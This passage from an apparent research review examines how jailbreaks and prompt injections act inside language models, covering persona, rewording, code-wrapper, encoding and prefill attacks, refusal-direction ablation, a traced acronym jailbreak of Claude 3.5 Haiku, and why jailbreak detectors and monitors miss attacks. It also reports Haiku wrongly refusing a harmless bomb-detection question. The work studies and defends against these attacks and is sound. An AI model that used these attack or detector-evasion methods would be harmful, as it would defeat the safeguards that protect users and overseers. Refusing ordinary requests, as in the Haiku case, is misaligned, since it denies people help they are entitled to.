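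The useful changes occur at different tokens depending on the layer. In layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the user's message. In layer 7 its selections did not strongly favor any type of token, and by layer 15 it mostly selected template tokens, along with some punctuation marks in the message. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar shift. We would expect this if early layers compute the request's meaning at its own tokens and later layers gather the result near the start of the reply, where the roleplay study found the weakened contrast.

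Kumar and Ahuja examine one case, in which a persona attack got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal: strengthening a feature that is active after harmful requests, and weakening one that is active after requests for computer code. They interpret this to mean that the attack suppressed a concept tied to refusal and made the task look like harmless programming.

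The same attack was much harder to interpret in layer 3, where the method needed five changes. One of the features had no clear meaning, and another was active on text about chemical companies. The model refused only after the fifth change, which strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. A short list of changes can therefore still be hard to understand, and Kumar and Ahuja largely attribute this to the limits of SAEs.

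Two points complicate the claim that each list explains its own jailbreak. First, matching the message tokens of the two prompts at random worked about as well as matching them in order, so the copied values may carry a general state that any refused request would supply, rather than something specific to the matching words. Second, changes that restore refusal need not reverse what the attack did. They could block the jailbroken answer at a later step, however the attack worked, so their success doesn't show how the attack prevented refusal.

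These tests usually count a reply as a refusal based only on whether its first token matches that of the original refusal. This misclassifies replies that start like a refusal and then comply. In 10% of Llama's eligible pairs, the refused and jailbroken replies already began with the same word. A check of complete replies to 50 attacks confirmed that LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the exact count of six.

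The case-by-case approach is still useful, particularly for showing that one attack can work through several concepts at once. But it doesn't rule out general patterns. Adding up many individual explanations revealed one such pattern, the shift from message tokens to template tokens.

### Prompt injection is readable early and reversible late

Prompt injection, a related kind of attack, shows how far apart detection and control can be. In a prompt injection, text in the model's input overrides the developer's instructions. The result may be harmless, so prompt injection is a parallel to jailbreaking, not an example of it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a customer-service assistant for an invented company and to discuss nothing else. They then sent 300 queries, some of which tried to make the model abandon that role.

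In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could tell attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy from the first layer onward. To find where the model's behaviour could change, the researchers took runs in which it obeyed an attack and replaced the activation of the last prompt token, one layer at a time, with the average from runs in which it resisted. This made the model resist in 15.5% of cases at layer 16 and about 90% at layer 24. In the other models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the replacement likewise had little effect in roughly the first two fifths of the layers and was most effective between 63% and 91% of the way through.

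To avoid merely comparing easy prompts with difficult ones, the researchers used a control in which the same prompts led to both outcomes across several sampled replies. On these prompts, inserting the average activation from resisting runs at layer 24 raised the probability of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93. Inserting the average from obedient runs left it nearly unchanged at 0.54, and a random change of the same size lowered it to 0.15.

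Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a leverage point, where the signal is concentrated enough to intercept, but don't conclude that the decision is made there. Replacing only the attention module's contribution at that layer changed the outcome in 21.4% of cases, and replacing only the MLP's did so equally often. Both rates are far lower than for replacing the whole activation, so most of the relevant signal reaches layer 24 from earlier layers.

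The weak effect in early layers can show only that the last token doesn't yet control the outcome there, not that those layers are unimportant. A replacement at the last token leaves every other token unchanged, so later attention modules can bring in information about the attack from the rest of the prompt and undo the change. LOCA restored refusals by changing early layers of Llama when it could choose tokens in the message. The two results are compatible if the relevant information is in the body of the prompt in early layers and reaches the final tokens in later ones.

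Detectors at early layers may rely on surface features of an attack. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of attacks, while one at layer 24 caught all of them. The first layer evidently represents an attack's spelling more than its purpose.

The late peak was much weaker outside the controlled setting. On a varied mix of attacks from two public collections, the replacement worked in 12% of cases at layer 24, compared with 1% for a random change. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before answering, the replacement worked in 21% of cases at the best layer. When Mistral-7B acted as a tool-using agent, replacing one token's activation did no better than a random change at any layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's behaviour is determined over several steps of generated text.

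## Does the model recognise the harm while it is writing the answer?

The model often recognises the harm while it is writing, at least when the answer is in ordinary prose. Recognition here means only that the model's activations, or its verdict when asked for one, separate harmful text from harmless text. Some attacks leave little sign of harm in the activations at the end of the prompt but produce a clear harm signal once the model is writing. But this recognition doesn't reliably stop the answer. The internal evidence comes from a few attacks on small open-weight models and one traced example in a commercial model.

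### What the reply adds

A model chooses each new token using the prompt and everything it has written so far. Suppose a user disguises the question about the neighbour's shed as a word puzzle that never mentions a neighbour or a padlock. At the last token of the prompt, the model may have computed only how to start solving the puzzle. If its reply then begins "To open your neighbour's padlock unnoticed", the model can use those words when choosing every later token. The same kind of probe that would find no sign of harm at the end of the prompt might find strong signs of it ten tokens later.

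If the harm reading is low before the model writes its first word, the model may recognise the harm later or not at all. Signals can also fade during a reply, as the refusal signal did after the opening apology in He and colleagues' AutoDAN example.

Once the model is writing a harmful answer, the text is full of harmful words, so a probe that fires on it may be detecting the subject rather than the model's recognition of harm. The best control would be harmless text on the same subject, such as a locksmith's advice on choosing a padlock that is hard to open.

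### Three attacks before and during the reply

The researchers behind *HARC* measured harm and refusal on both sides of the first word, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the reply, they averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text: harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals. The models refuse plain harmful requests, so the researchers obtained the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction while the model wrote. They then computed

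harmfulness during the reply = harmful answers − harmless answers

refusal during the reply = refusals − harmful answers,

using the average activation for each kind of text and scaling both results to length one. The second formula compares two responses to harmful requests, which removes much of the effect of the subject. The first does not. The paper's own examples set the opening of a bomb recipe against a list of books on Roman history, so the harmfulness direction could partly represent dangerous subjects in general.

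They applied these directions to three kinds of successful attack. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR uses a second model to reword the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The results below are from layer 27 of Llama.

| Prompt | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | During the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High on both |
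| DAN (persona) | High | Low | With plain harmful requests |
| PAIR (rewording) | Below harmless requests | High | With plain harmful requests |
| CodeAttack (code) | Low | Low | Weaker on both, in a region of its own |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low on both |

PAIR is the clearest case of late recognition. At the end of the instruction, its reworded requests looked less harmful than ordinary harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to wording that resembles educational or safety material. During the reply, the same runs were among the most harmful by the model's own measure.

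The high refusal reading for PAIR is harder to explain, because the model went on to answer. It also conflicts with the claim in the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. He and colleagues' results for PAIR in Llama 2 7B suggest that a stronger push towards agreement may have outweighed the refusal signal.

PAIR prompts may still carry information about harm despite their low harmfulness reading. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a linear classifier trained on harmful and harmless requests detected PAIR attacks well from prompt activations alone. The paper studied diffusion language models, which start with blank positions for the whole reply and fill them in over several steps. If the same holds in Llama, PAIR's rewording moved the harm signal away from the direction that the *HARC* researchers measured, much as Mishra and colleagues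 found for persuasive prompts.

Diffusion models also allow a test that ordinary models don't, because they compute activations at the reply's positions before any words are there. On an attack called DIJA, a classifier on those blank positions caught many harmful requests that the prompt classifier missed. Before the model has written anything, then, activations that already reflect the upcoming reply may contain some of the information that the prompt classifier misses.

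### The readings at different depths

The pattern in Llama doesn't depend on layer 27. Plain harmful requests and DAN prompts activated the prompt's harmfulness direction from about layer 12 to layer 28. PAIR prompts scored below zero on this direction in nearly every layer, most strongly in the first few and the last few, and CodeAttack stayed near zero throughout. During the reply, the harmfulness direction was strongly active from layer 8 to layer 28 for plain harmful requests, DAN and PAIR, and moderately active for CodeAttack.

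How well the readings separate harm from refusal changes with depth. Around layer 12 of Llama, the directions for harm and refusal overlap heavily, both in the prompt and in the reply, so a high score there doesn't show which of the two is present. During the reply, their cosine similarity fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen, it rose with depth from 0.42 to 0.69.

This overlap affects the claim in *HARC* that the refusal signal also returns while the model writes a jailbroken answer. If an activation starts at the average for harmless answers and moves 10 units only along the harmfulness direction, its refusal score rises by 10 times the cosine similarity, which is 2.7 units in Llama and 6.9 in Qwen at layer 27. Part of the returning refusal signal would therefore appear even if the model represented only harm. The refusal direction also runs from harmful answers to refusals,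 so a jailbroken answer can score well above harmless answers on it and still be far from a refusal.

The three attacks were also less distinct in Qwen than in Llama. One description of the results places both DAN and PAIR at moderate to high levels of harm and refusal before the reply, with DAN nearer to plain harmful requests. Another, based on average cosines across the layers, puts PAIR's harmfulness below zero in both models. The two descriptions could be compatible if they use different baselines, but the claim that one attack removes refusal and another removes harm is well supported only in Llama. In both models, DAN and PAIR move close to plain harmful requests during the reply.

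CodeAttack is the main exception to late recognition, and the paper describes it inconsistently. One passage reports that the model partly recognises the harm in CodeAttack replies, while another lists CodeAttack among the attacks that the model treats as fully benign before and during the reply. In the late layers of Llama, CodeAttack replies scored below zero on refusal. Either the model fails to recognise harmful content written as code, or directions computed from prose do not capture how it represents that content. The researchers suggest including such attacks when computing the directions, which would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

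### Is the recognition too late?

According to *HARC*, the signals during DAN and PAIR replies come too late to redirect an answer to which the prompt has already committed the model. That is a plausible reading, and earlier research found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. But the measurements don't test it. The researchers didn't strengthen the signal earlier in the reply of an unmodified model to see whether it would then refuse. (Their training method, which ties harm to refusal, changes the model itself.)

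The timing is also uncertain. For each kind of prompt, the researchers plotted the token at which the signal peaked, because harm appears at different points in different attacks. The peak doesn't show whether the signal became strong before the first harmful detail or after most of them.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) approaches timing through the model's output probabilities. At points during the reply, its method adds the words "Note that this is" and calculates how likely the model finds the continuation "illegal and unethical". The score is

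loss = average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the continuation.

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. A low loss means the warning fits what the model has just written. The lowest loss during writing separated harmful replies from harmless ones better than the loss at the end, possibly because a harmful reply can finish on an innocuous remark.

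That result supports the idea that the model recognises the harm while writing, and it doesn't rely on a harmfulness direction. But the warning might also fit a news report about a crime, so the score has the same difficulty distinguishing harmful help from a harmful subject. A long reply is also more likely to contain at least one low value.

### One jailbreak traced word by word

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the sequence of events most closely. It traces a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a replacement model with 30 million features in place of the MLPs, and used it to graph the features that contributed to a chosen token of the reply. Because the replacement is approximate, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing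 features in Haiku itself.

The first prompt was a plain request for instructions to make a bomb, which Haiku refused. Features for "bomb", together with the word "make", activated features for making a bomb. These in turn activated features for dangerous requests and then features for refusal. The refusal features made "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals, more likely.

The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a meaningless phrase. Haiku wrote out the hidden word, gave one sentence of general instructions, and then declined to give details. The attack is useful here because it only partly succeeded, so the same reply contains both compliance and refusal.

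| Point in the reply | Internal signs of harm | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | No representation of the hidden word as a whole | Spells out the word |
| After the hidden word | Two relevant features, at about 30% and 10% of their highest level for the plain request | Begins to explain |
| After "To make a bomb," | Bomb-making features at about 80% of their level for the plain request | Continues, with about a 5% chance of starting a refusal |
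| At the next sentence | Features for harmful requests promote "However" | Refuses to give details |

Haiku had not yet recognised what the request was about when it began its answer, so there was no recognition of harm to suppress. It extracted the letters in parallel, and each one separately made the right spelling more likely, without the model combining them into the concept of a bomb. Consistent with this, it had roughly a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word. A measurement of harm recognition at the end of this prompt would therefore be low.

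Once the model had written the word "bomb", it represented both a bomb and a request for instructions, but the features for making a bomb were not yet active. To test whether this explained the lack of refusal, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of those features at the hidden word. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse at once. Strengthening general features for the word "bomb" never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. The successful change was ten times as strong as the feature's later activation, so the experiment shows that this route to refusal exists, but not that a normal level of activity would have been enough.

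The missing step came when Haiku restated the request in its own words, but by then it was in the middle of a sentence. Shortly afterwards, about 30% of the possible continuations still avoided giving specific instructions, but after the first specific detail the model almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. Kwon's experiments on prefilled replies also suggest that a model keeps going mainly because it tends to continue text that has already been started.

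In this example, the model recognised the harm before writing most of the harmful content, but this changed the reply only at the next sentence. In the graph, features marking a new sentence combined with those for harmful requests to promote "However". To test this, the researchers switched off the new-sentence features. With attention held fixed, Haiku mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change as well, it continued to comply. The sentence break therefore seems to matter mainly because it affects where the model directs its attention, but their method doesn't trace how attention patterns form.

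### A similar prompt, refused for a different reason

It is unknown how far this sequence applies to other jailbreaks. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. The graphs also don't show why a feature stayed inactive, which is the central question when a model fails to refuse. Even in this attack, changing one word of the phrase made Haiku likely to refuse soon after restating the request.

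Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary follow-up results in which little of the original explanation held after a small change to the prompt. Chen and Lindsey examined a version that spelled out the dangerous word with spaces between its letters, which Haiku refused. They had expected this case to fall between the plain request and the successful jailbreak, with the same bomb-making features behind the refusal, but those features played no clear part. When they traced the refusal backwards, they mostly reached error terms, the part of Haiku's activity that the replacement model fails to reproduce.

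The graph suggested that the word "make" had little influence, so the researchers replaced it with "detect". Haiku refused this harmless question too, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create a bomb. When they put the harmless question into the successful jailbreak's wrapper, Haiku answered it normally. The spaced-out spelling itself made refusal more likely, perhaps because it resembled attacks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, although the researchers found no direct evidence for this explanation.

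A refusal during an attack is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood the harm in the request. The experiment also shows that the momentum of a sentence already begun can favour refusal. After Haiku had begun "I do not provide", it had to name something to refuse, and it named bomb-making even though the user had asked about detection. When Anthropic's researchers strongly suppressed the features for an assistant refusing, Haiku instead continued with "bomb detection", which matched the question.

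### Asking the model afterwards

The evidence from a larger, more recent model is behavioural. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at Anthropic that prompts Claude to assess each conversation immediately after responding. The assessment records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

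With Claude Fable 5, the self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier is itself a language model working from written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement with another model. The false-positive rate is the percentage of conversations the classifier considered harmless that self-assessment flagged. If the classifier flagged 100 conversations in 100,000, self-assessment would flag 78 of those and about 999 of the rest. Some of the 999 might be real misuse that the classifier missed, and Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

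These figures show that a model can often recognise a harmful conversation it has just taken part in. But they cover every flagged conversation, including plain harmful requests that Claude refused, so they don't measure how often it recognises its own jailbroken answers. That rate could be much lower. If 70 of every 100 flagged conversations were refusals and self-assessment caught all of them, an overall rate of 78% would mean that it caught only 8 of the other 30.

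The assessment also comes after the answer, in response to a direct question about safety. It reuses stored results from the model's computation while reading and writing the conversation, so those results must contain enough information to identify the harm. But they also contain the content of the conversation, and the model may not work out that this content is harmful until it is asked. A correct assessment therefore doesn't show whether a harm signal was active throughout the answer or appeared only afterwards.

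## Can a jailbroken answer be told from ordinary help with a harmless request?

Researchers can usually tell a jailbroken answer from ordinary help with a harmless request by looking at the model's activations, but most of their tests show only that the model received different prompts. The model helps in both cases, so a detector can't rely on whether it refused. The detector could be picking up the harmful content of the request, the unusual text wrapped around it, or a conflict between a strong harm signal and a helpful reply. A reported internal signature of jailbreaking could reflect any of these.

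A jailbroken answer would show a different route from ordinary help only if the model registered harm and answered anyway. Something must then have weakened or outweighed the path to refusal, whereas a model helping with a harmless request has no strong harm signal to override. Harmful content and jailbreak wrappers also change the model's activations, but these are differences in the input. Activations differ between a question about padlocks and one about cakes too, and that doesn't show that the model answers them by different routes.

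Suppose researchers had a perfect detector of each kind, where the content detector fires whenever the model represents a request as harmful.

| Run | Content detector | Wrapper detector | Conflict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, answered | silent | silent | silent |
| Plain harmful request, refused | fires | silent | silent |
| Harmless request in a wrapper, answered | silent | fires | silent |
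| Harmful request in a wrapper, refused | fires | fires | silent |
| Jailbroken answer, harm registered | fires | fires | fires |
| Jailbroken answer, harm not registered | silent | fires | silent |

The case in the last row looks the same as a harmless request in the same wrapper. If the model never detects the harm, it may produce the answer just as it produces ordinary help. Some code attacks may work this way, since *HARC* found only weak harm signals in them, even while the model was writing its answer.

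Combining the content and wrapper detectors doesn't give a conflict detector. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examines JBShield, which combines them in roughly this way. JBShield computes a "toxic" direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction by comparing jailbreaks with the bare harmful requests inside them. It flags a prompt only if the prompt scores high on both. In principle, this rule passes a harmless question in a wrapper. But it also flags attacks that the model refuses, so it can't identify what is distinctive about the runs in which the model answers.

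### Separation without any safety training

Kadali and Papalexakis (*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, 2026) report that jailbreak prompts are easy to distinguish from harmless ones in eight models. These are three base models (GPT-J-6B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), three instruction-tuned versions of these, a Llama model altered to remove its refusals, and Mamba-2.8B, which does not use attention. The prompts come from a public dataset that labels each one "benign" or "jailbreak", and the jailbreaks mainly use personas, role-play and explicit orders to ignore safety rules.

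At each layer, the researchers arranged the activations in a three-way table, with one entry for every prompt *n*, token position *t* and dimension *d* of the activation. They then approximated the table with 20 patterns:

activation(*n*, *t*, *d*) ≈ sum over the patterns of a(*n*) × b(*t*) × c(*d*).

For each pattern, a is its strength in a given prompt, b is its profile across token positions, and c is its profile across dimensions. This reduces every prompt to 20 strengths, which the researchers used to train a simple classifier. The classifier separated the two kinds of prompt well in every model, starting in the early layers. Using the outputs of the attention modules also worked well.

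Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that models encode adversarial intent shortly after they process the text, but the results from base models suggest a more modest explanation. GPT-J was never trained to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak has no trained refusal to overcome. The classifier must be using the content or the wrapper in that model, and it may be doing the same in the safety-trained ones. It was also trained on labels for prompts, not replies, and those labels didn't indicate which attacks worked.

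The harmless prompts are a weak control because the researchers describe no matching for wrapper or length. Length alone could separate them from the jailbreak prompts, since the researchers padded all prompts to a common number of tokens. For example, a 30-token question would have padding from position 31 onwards, while a 400-token persona prompt would have it only from position 401. A pattern concentrated on positions 31 to 400 would then separate the two regardless of what they asked for. A classifier given only the token count would show how much of the result length explains. Testing harmless requests inside the jailbreak wrappers, as Bosco and Srinivasan did, would show how much the wrapper explains.

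### What skipping layers stopped

Kadali and Papalexakis also tried to use the signature to stop jailbreaks. They tested this only on the Llama model without refusals, reasoning that any improvement could not then be due to safety training. At every layer, their classifier estimated the probability that the prompt was a jailbreak, and the model skipped the layers where this probability exceeded 0.7.

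On 100 new jailbreak prompts and 100 new harmless ones, skipping layers stopped 78 of the jailbreaks and left 94 of the harmless answers intact. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona or role-play prompts, which often repeat their instructions throughout the text. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 harmless answers intact.

The researchers counted an attack among the 78 stopped if the reply was harmless, truncated, repetitive or incoherent, and they don't report how many replies fell into each group. Since this model had lost its refusals, many of the 78 may have been broken text. The researchers also don't report a run of the same jailbreaks without the intervention, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway.

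The model skipped a layer only where the classifier suspected an attack, so it probably skipped few layers on harmless prompts. The figure of 94 therefore also doesn't show that the skipped layers matter only for jailbreaks. A fairer comparison would skip the same layers on jailbreak and harmless prompts. If that also ruined the harmless answers, the layers would be necessary for answering in general. The researchers caution that a layer with good separation does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

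### The same framing with a harmless goal

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, use better-matched prompts. They divide a request into its goal (what the user wants) and its framing (how the user presents it). A film script could frame a question about cheating in an exam or one about protecting a film from piracy.

They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreaks and harmless requests, each in two ways, by changing the goal but keeping the framing and by changing the framing but keeping the goal. This produced 5,286 prompts, including the originals. Adding each goal as a bare request brought the total to 6,269, which yielded 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing.

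This is a stronger test because a detector can no longer identify jailbreaks from the framing alone. If half the film scripts have harmless goals, a detector that flags every film script is right about only half of them.

The matching is still imperfect. GPT-4.1 rewrote whole prompts, so two prompts with the "same" framing can differ in much more than the goal. Some harmless goals also became less clearly harmless. In one published example, a request to describe how cults have indoctrinated people became a novelist's request for step-by-step recruitment and manipulation techniques, but kept its benign label. The roleplay study by Chowdhury and colleagues has a related problem, since nobody independently validated its harmless counterparts.

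Farzam and colleagues' method has two stages. The first learns to separate goal from framing, and the second looks for unusual framings:

1. Two small networks take an activation from one layer of the unmodified model. One turns it into a goal vector and the other into a framing vector.
2. Training brings together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal and pushes the others apart. It does the same for framing.
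3. A penalty discourages the two vectors from overlapping, and a third network has to rebuild the original activation from both, so that they don't lose too much information.
4. The detector collects framing vectors from about 1,200 harmless prompts, rescales them, and finds the directions that account for 80% of their variation.
5. For a new prompt, it measures how much of the framing vector lies outside those directions. It flags the prompt if this amount exceeds the 95th percentile.

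One version of the detector uses the final layer. The other uses the layer in the second half of the model that best separates 125 harmless and 125 harmful calibration prompts. The table compares both versions' accuracy with JBShield's on the paired prompts. The columns for new goals come from a test in which the researchers left whole categories, such as fraud, out of the harmless reference set.

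| Model | JBShield | Final layer | Final layer, new goals | Selected layer | Selected layer, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 69% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 79% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 67% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 74% | 80% |
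| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 72% | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 73% | 89% | 75% |

The selected-layer version beat JBShield in every model, though only by one point in Llama 3. The paired prompts were also much harder than the jailbreaks they came from. In Vicuna 7B, the final-layer version scored 97% on the original jailbreaks but 67% on the paired set, and JBShield scored 91% and 60%. The matched harmless prompts are a likely reason for the lower scores, but the paired set also contains new framings of the harmful goals.

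### What the accuracy figures hide

A detector can reach a respectable accuracy while flagging most of the harmless prompts in a wrapper. Farzam and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Together, the two figures are enough to work out how many of all the test prompts were correctly flagged jailbreaks:

correct alarms = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

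In Llama 2, the final-layer version of the detector had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70, so it correctly flagged about 49% of the test prompts (0.70 × 0.42 / 0.60) and misclassified 42%. The remaining 9% were harmless prompts that it correctly let through. If half the test prompts were harmless, it wrongly flagged about four-fifths of them.

On new goals, the final-layer version's accuracy in Llama 2 rises from 58% to 69%, but flagging every prompt would have scored at least about 66%. This follows from the same calculation, since an F1 of 0.81 implies that correctly flagged jailbreaks made up about 66% of the test. For Llama 3, the selected-layer version's accuracy of 83% and F1 of 0.69 imply that harmless prompts it correctly passed made up about 64% of the test, so flagging nothing would have scored at least that much.

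The researchers conclude that the gap between familiar and new goals is small in most cases. The changing mix of prompts makes that hard to judge, and some drops are large, such as from 94% to 65% in Qwen2.5 and from 81% to 59% in Vicuna 13B. The goals are also new only in a limited sense, because the researchers kept these categories out of the reference set but don't describe retraining, without those categories, the networks that separate goal from framing.

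If a harmful and a harmless prompt had the same framing, a perfect framing vector would be identical for both, and a detector based on it could do no better than chance. The detector can beat chance on well-matched prompts only if the framing vector also contains information about the goal. It does, since a prompt's goal accounts for 18% to 26% of the variation in its framing vector, depending on the model. The prompt's framing accounts for only slightly more, at 22% to 29%. Farzam and colleagues consider some of this leakage of goal information unavoidable, because not every goal fits every framing, and useful for detection.

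So the detector may be responding to harmful content, or to an odd combination of goal and framing. Neither would show that the model took a different route to its answer, and these tests define a jailbreak by its harmful goal, whether or not the model complied. Farzam and colleagues also found that goal and framing are easiest to read at different layers, and they suggest this means that models process them through distinct pathways. The finding alone can't establish that, because a model can represent two things most clearly at different layers without using separate mechanisms for them.

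### An outlier is only unusual

Derya and Sunar take another approach, which needs no examples of jailbreaks. In Llama 3 8B, they measure how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and at the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt. They then calculate how far the prompt lies from a group of ordinary prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

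Here x is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Unlike ordinary distance, this measure accounts for which combinations of values are normal. Suppose two readings each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is much larger because one reading is very rarely high when the other is low.

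For each prompt, the researchers calculated the distance to a harmless group and to a plainly harmful group, and kept the smaller. The median was 2.7 for both new harmless and new harmful prompts. It was 7.1 for prompts with optimised suffixes, which the researchers had designed to get past JBShield. A threshold of about 4.7 flagged all 164 of these prompts, along with 7% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the plainly harmful ones.

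A large distance means that a prompt resembles neither the harmless nor the plainly harmful requests, both of which the method treats as normal. It does not measure harm, since the median distance is as low for plainly harmful requests as for harmless ones. Both groups consisted of plain requests, so a harmless question might also be an outlier if it were followed by random symbols or written in a language that neither group contained.

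The results for other attacks fit this interpretation. The detector caught all 50 harmful prompts in Zulu and all 50 in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It caught only 58% of PAIR's fluent rewordings. Derya and Sunar say this rate is low because PAIR prompts resemble harmless ones. Testing harmless requests in Zulu and Base64 would show whether the detector responds to anything beyond the unusual form, but they report no such tests.

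One possible sign of conflict is how the optimised prompts' alignment with the refusal direction changes between layers. Harmless and harmful prompts generally lie on opposite sides of zero on this measure. The optimised prompts lie close to zero at layer 18 but have moved towards the harmful side by layer 32. The attack may have suppressed a signal that later layers partly restored. But the attack was designed to change this alignment, so the unusual profile is partly a product of the design. The refusal direction can also mix harm with refusal, which makes it difficult to say whether any restored signal represents harm, refusal or both.

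### Looking for the conflict directly

Prefilled replies offer a cleaner test because they leave the prompt unchanged, with no wrapper. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under this attack scored 0.975 for harm, and those it refused without the attack scored 0.966. Harmless requests averaged 0.055. The harm score therefore distinguishes these jailbroken answers from ordinary help but not from refusals, which can be recognized from the reply itself.

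That combination is a conflict as the table defines it, and it is the best evidence here that some jailbroken answers differ from ordinary help in more than their wrapper. But it is limited evidence about how the model writes the answer, because Kwon's base-model results suggest ordinary continuation of the supplied words. The route may differ because the model answers despite a harm signal, even if it then produces the words in the usual way.

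A conflict detector also inherits its harm probe's mistakes. On a set of questions designed to test reactions to alarming words, Kwon's probe gave harmful questions an average score of only 0.49, and 12% of the harmless ones scored above 0.5. Training the probe on more varied harmful prompts raised those false alarms to 64%. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in the same collection. One of these questions is how to kill a Python process (a running program). If a probe marks that question as harmful and the model answers it, the detector will report a conflict even though the model only gave ordinary help.

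For attacks that change the prompt, the closest thing to a conflict detector is the method in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It compares a prompt's activations at every layer with those of a bank of known prompts, and records how highly harmless prompts rank among the nearest neighbours. Harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout. Jailbreak prompts tend to start near harmful ones and move towards harmless ones in later layers, as expected if the model first detects the harm and then prepares to help.

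In Llama 2 7B, this method caught 95% of jailbreak prompts while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. The 2% rate makes it unlikely that the detector responds only to vocabulary. But the harmless prompts came from general instructions and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They did not use the same wrappers as the attacks, and a long role-play wrapper might produce a similar drift around a harmless question. The detector also learns only what harmless paths look like and flags departures from them, so it may flag a jailbreak that the model refuses as readily as one that it answers.

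## Do models altered to comply with harmful requests follow the same route?

Some altered models seem to recognise harm and answer anyway, much as some jailbroken models do, but others show weaker recognition or more general damage. An altered model's weights have been changed so that it answers harmful requests the original refused. It answers them when a user asks plainly, so a researcher can give both models the same request, with no jailbreak wording to affect the measurement. Any difference in their activations at the prompt must then come from the change in weights.

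Altered models also help to separate harm from refusal, because they answer many harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* showed that harmful requests that a safety-trained model answers are hard to collect. However, changing the weights can shift the representation of harm, so a direction taken from the original model may not fit the altered one.

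### Three alterations with similar behaviour

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares three ways of altering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model to imitate harmful answers. Harmful reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards those that a judge model rates as more harmful. The third method, also used in the original refusal-direction experiments, edits the weights so that they can no longer add anything along the refusal direction to the model's activations. The paper calls all three jailbreaks, although none involves an attack in the prompt.

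On two collections of plain harmful requests, all the altered models scored close to 5, the maximum for harmfulness. The Llama versions differed more on a third set of prompts, where the fine-tuned model complied with 46%, the one without its refusal direction with 78%, and the reinforcement-learned one with 81%. The three Qwen versions complied with 67% to 74%.

Fine-tuning also cut Llama's score on school maths problems from 76.9% to 2.4%, and its score on a coding test from 68.3% to zero. The Llama trained with reinforcement learning kept its original level on both. So when the fine-tuned Llama does badly on a test of harm recognition, it may have lost the ability to recognise harm or just the ability to do the test.

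### Altered models can still rate requests as harmful

Kabir and Tiganj asked each model to rate harmful requests instead of answering them. The model rated how far each request violated a safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. They read each rating from the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of answer letters, so a rambling reply could not affect the rating.

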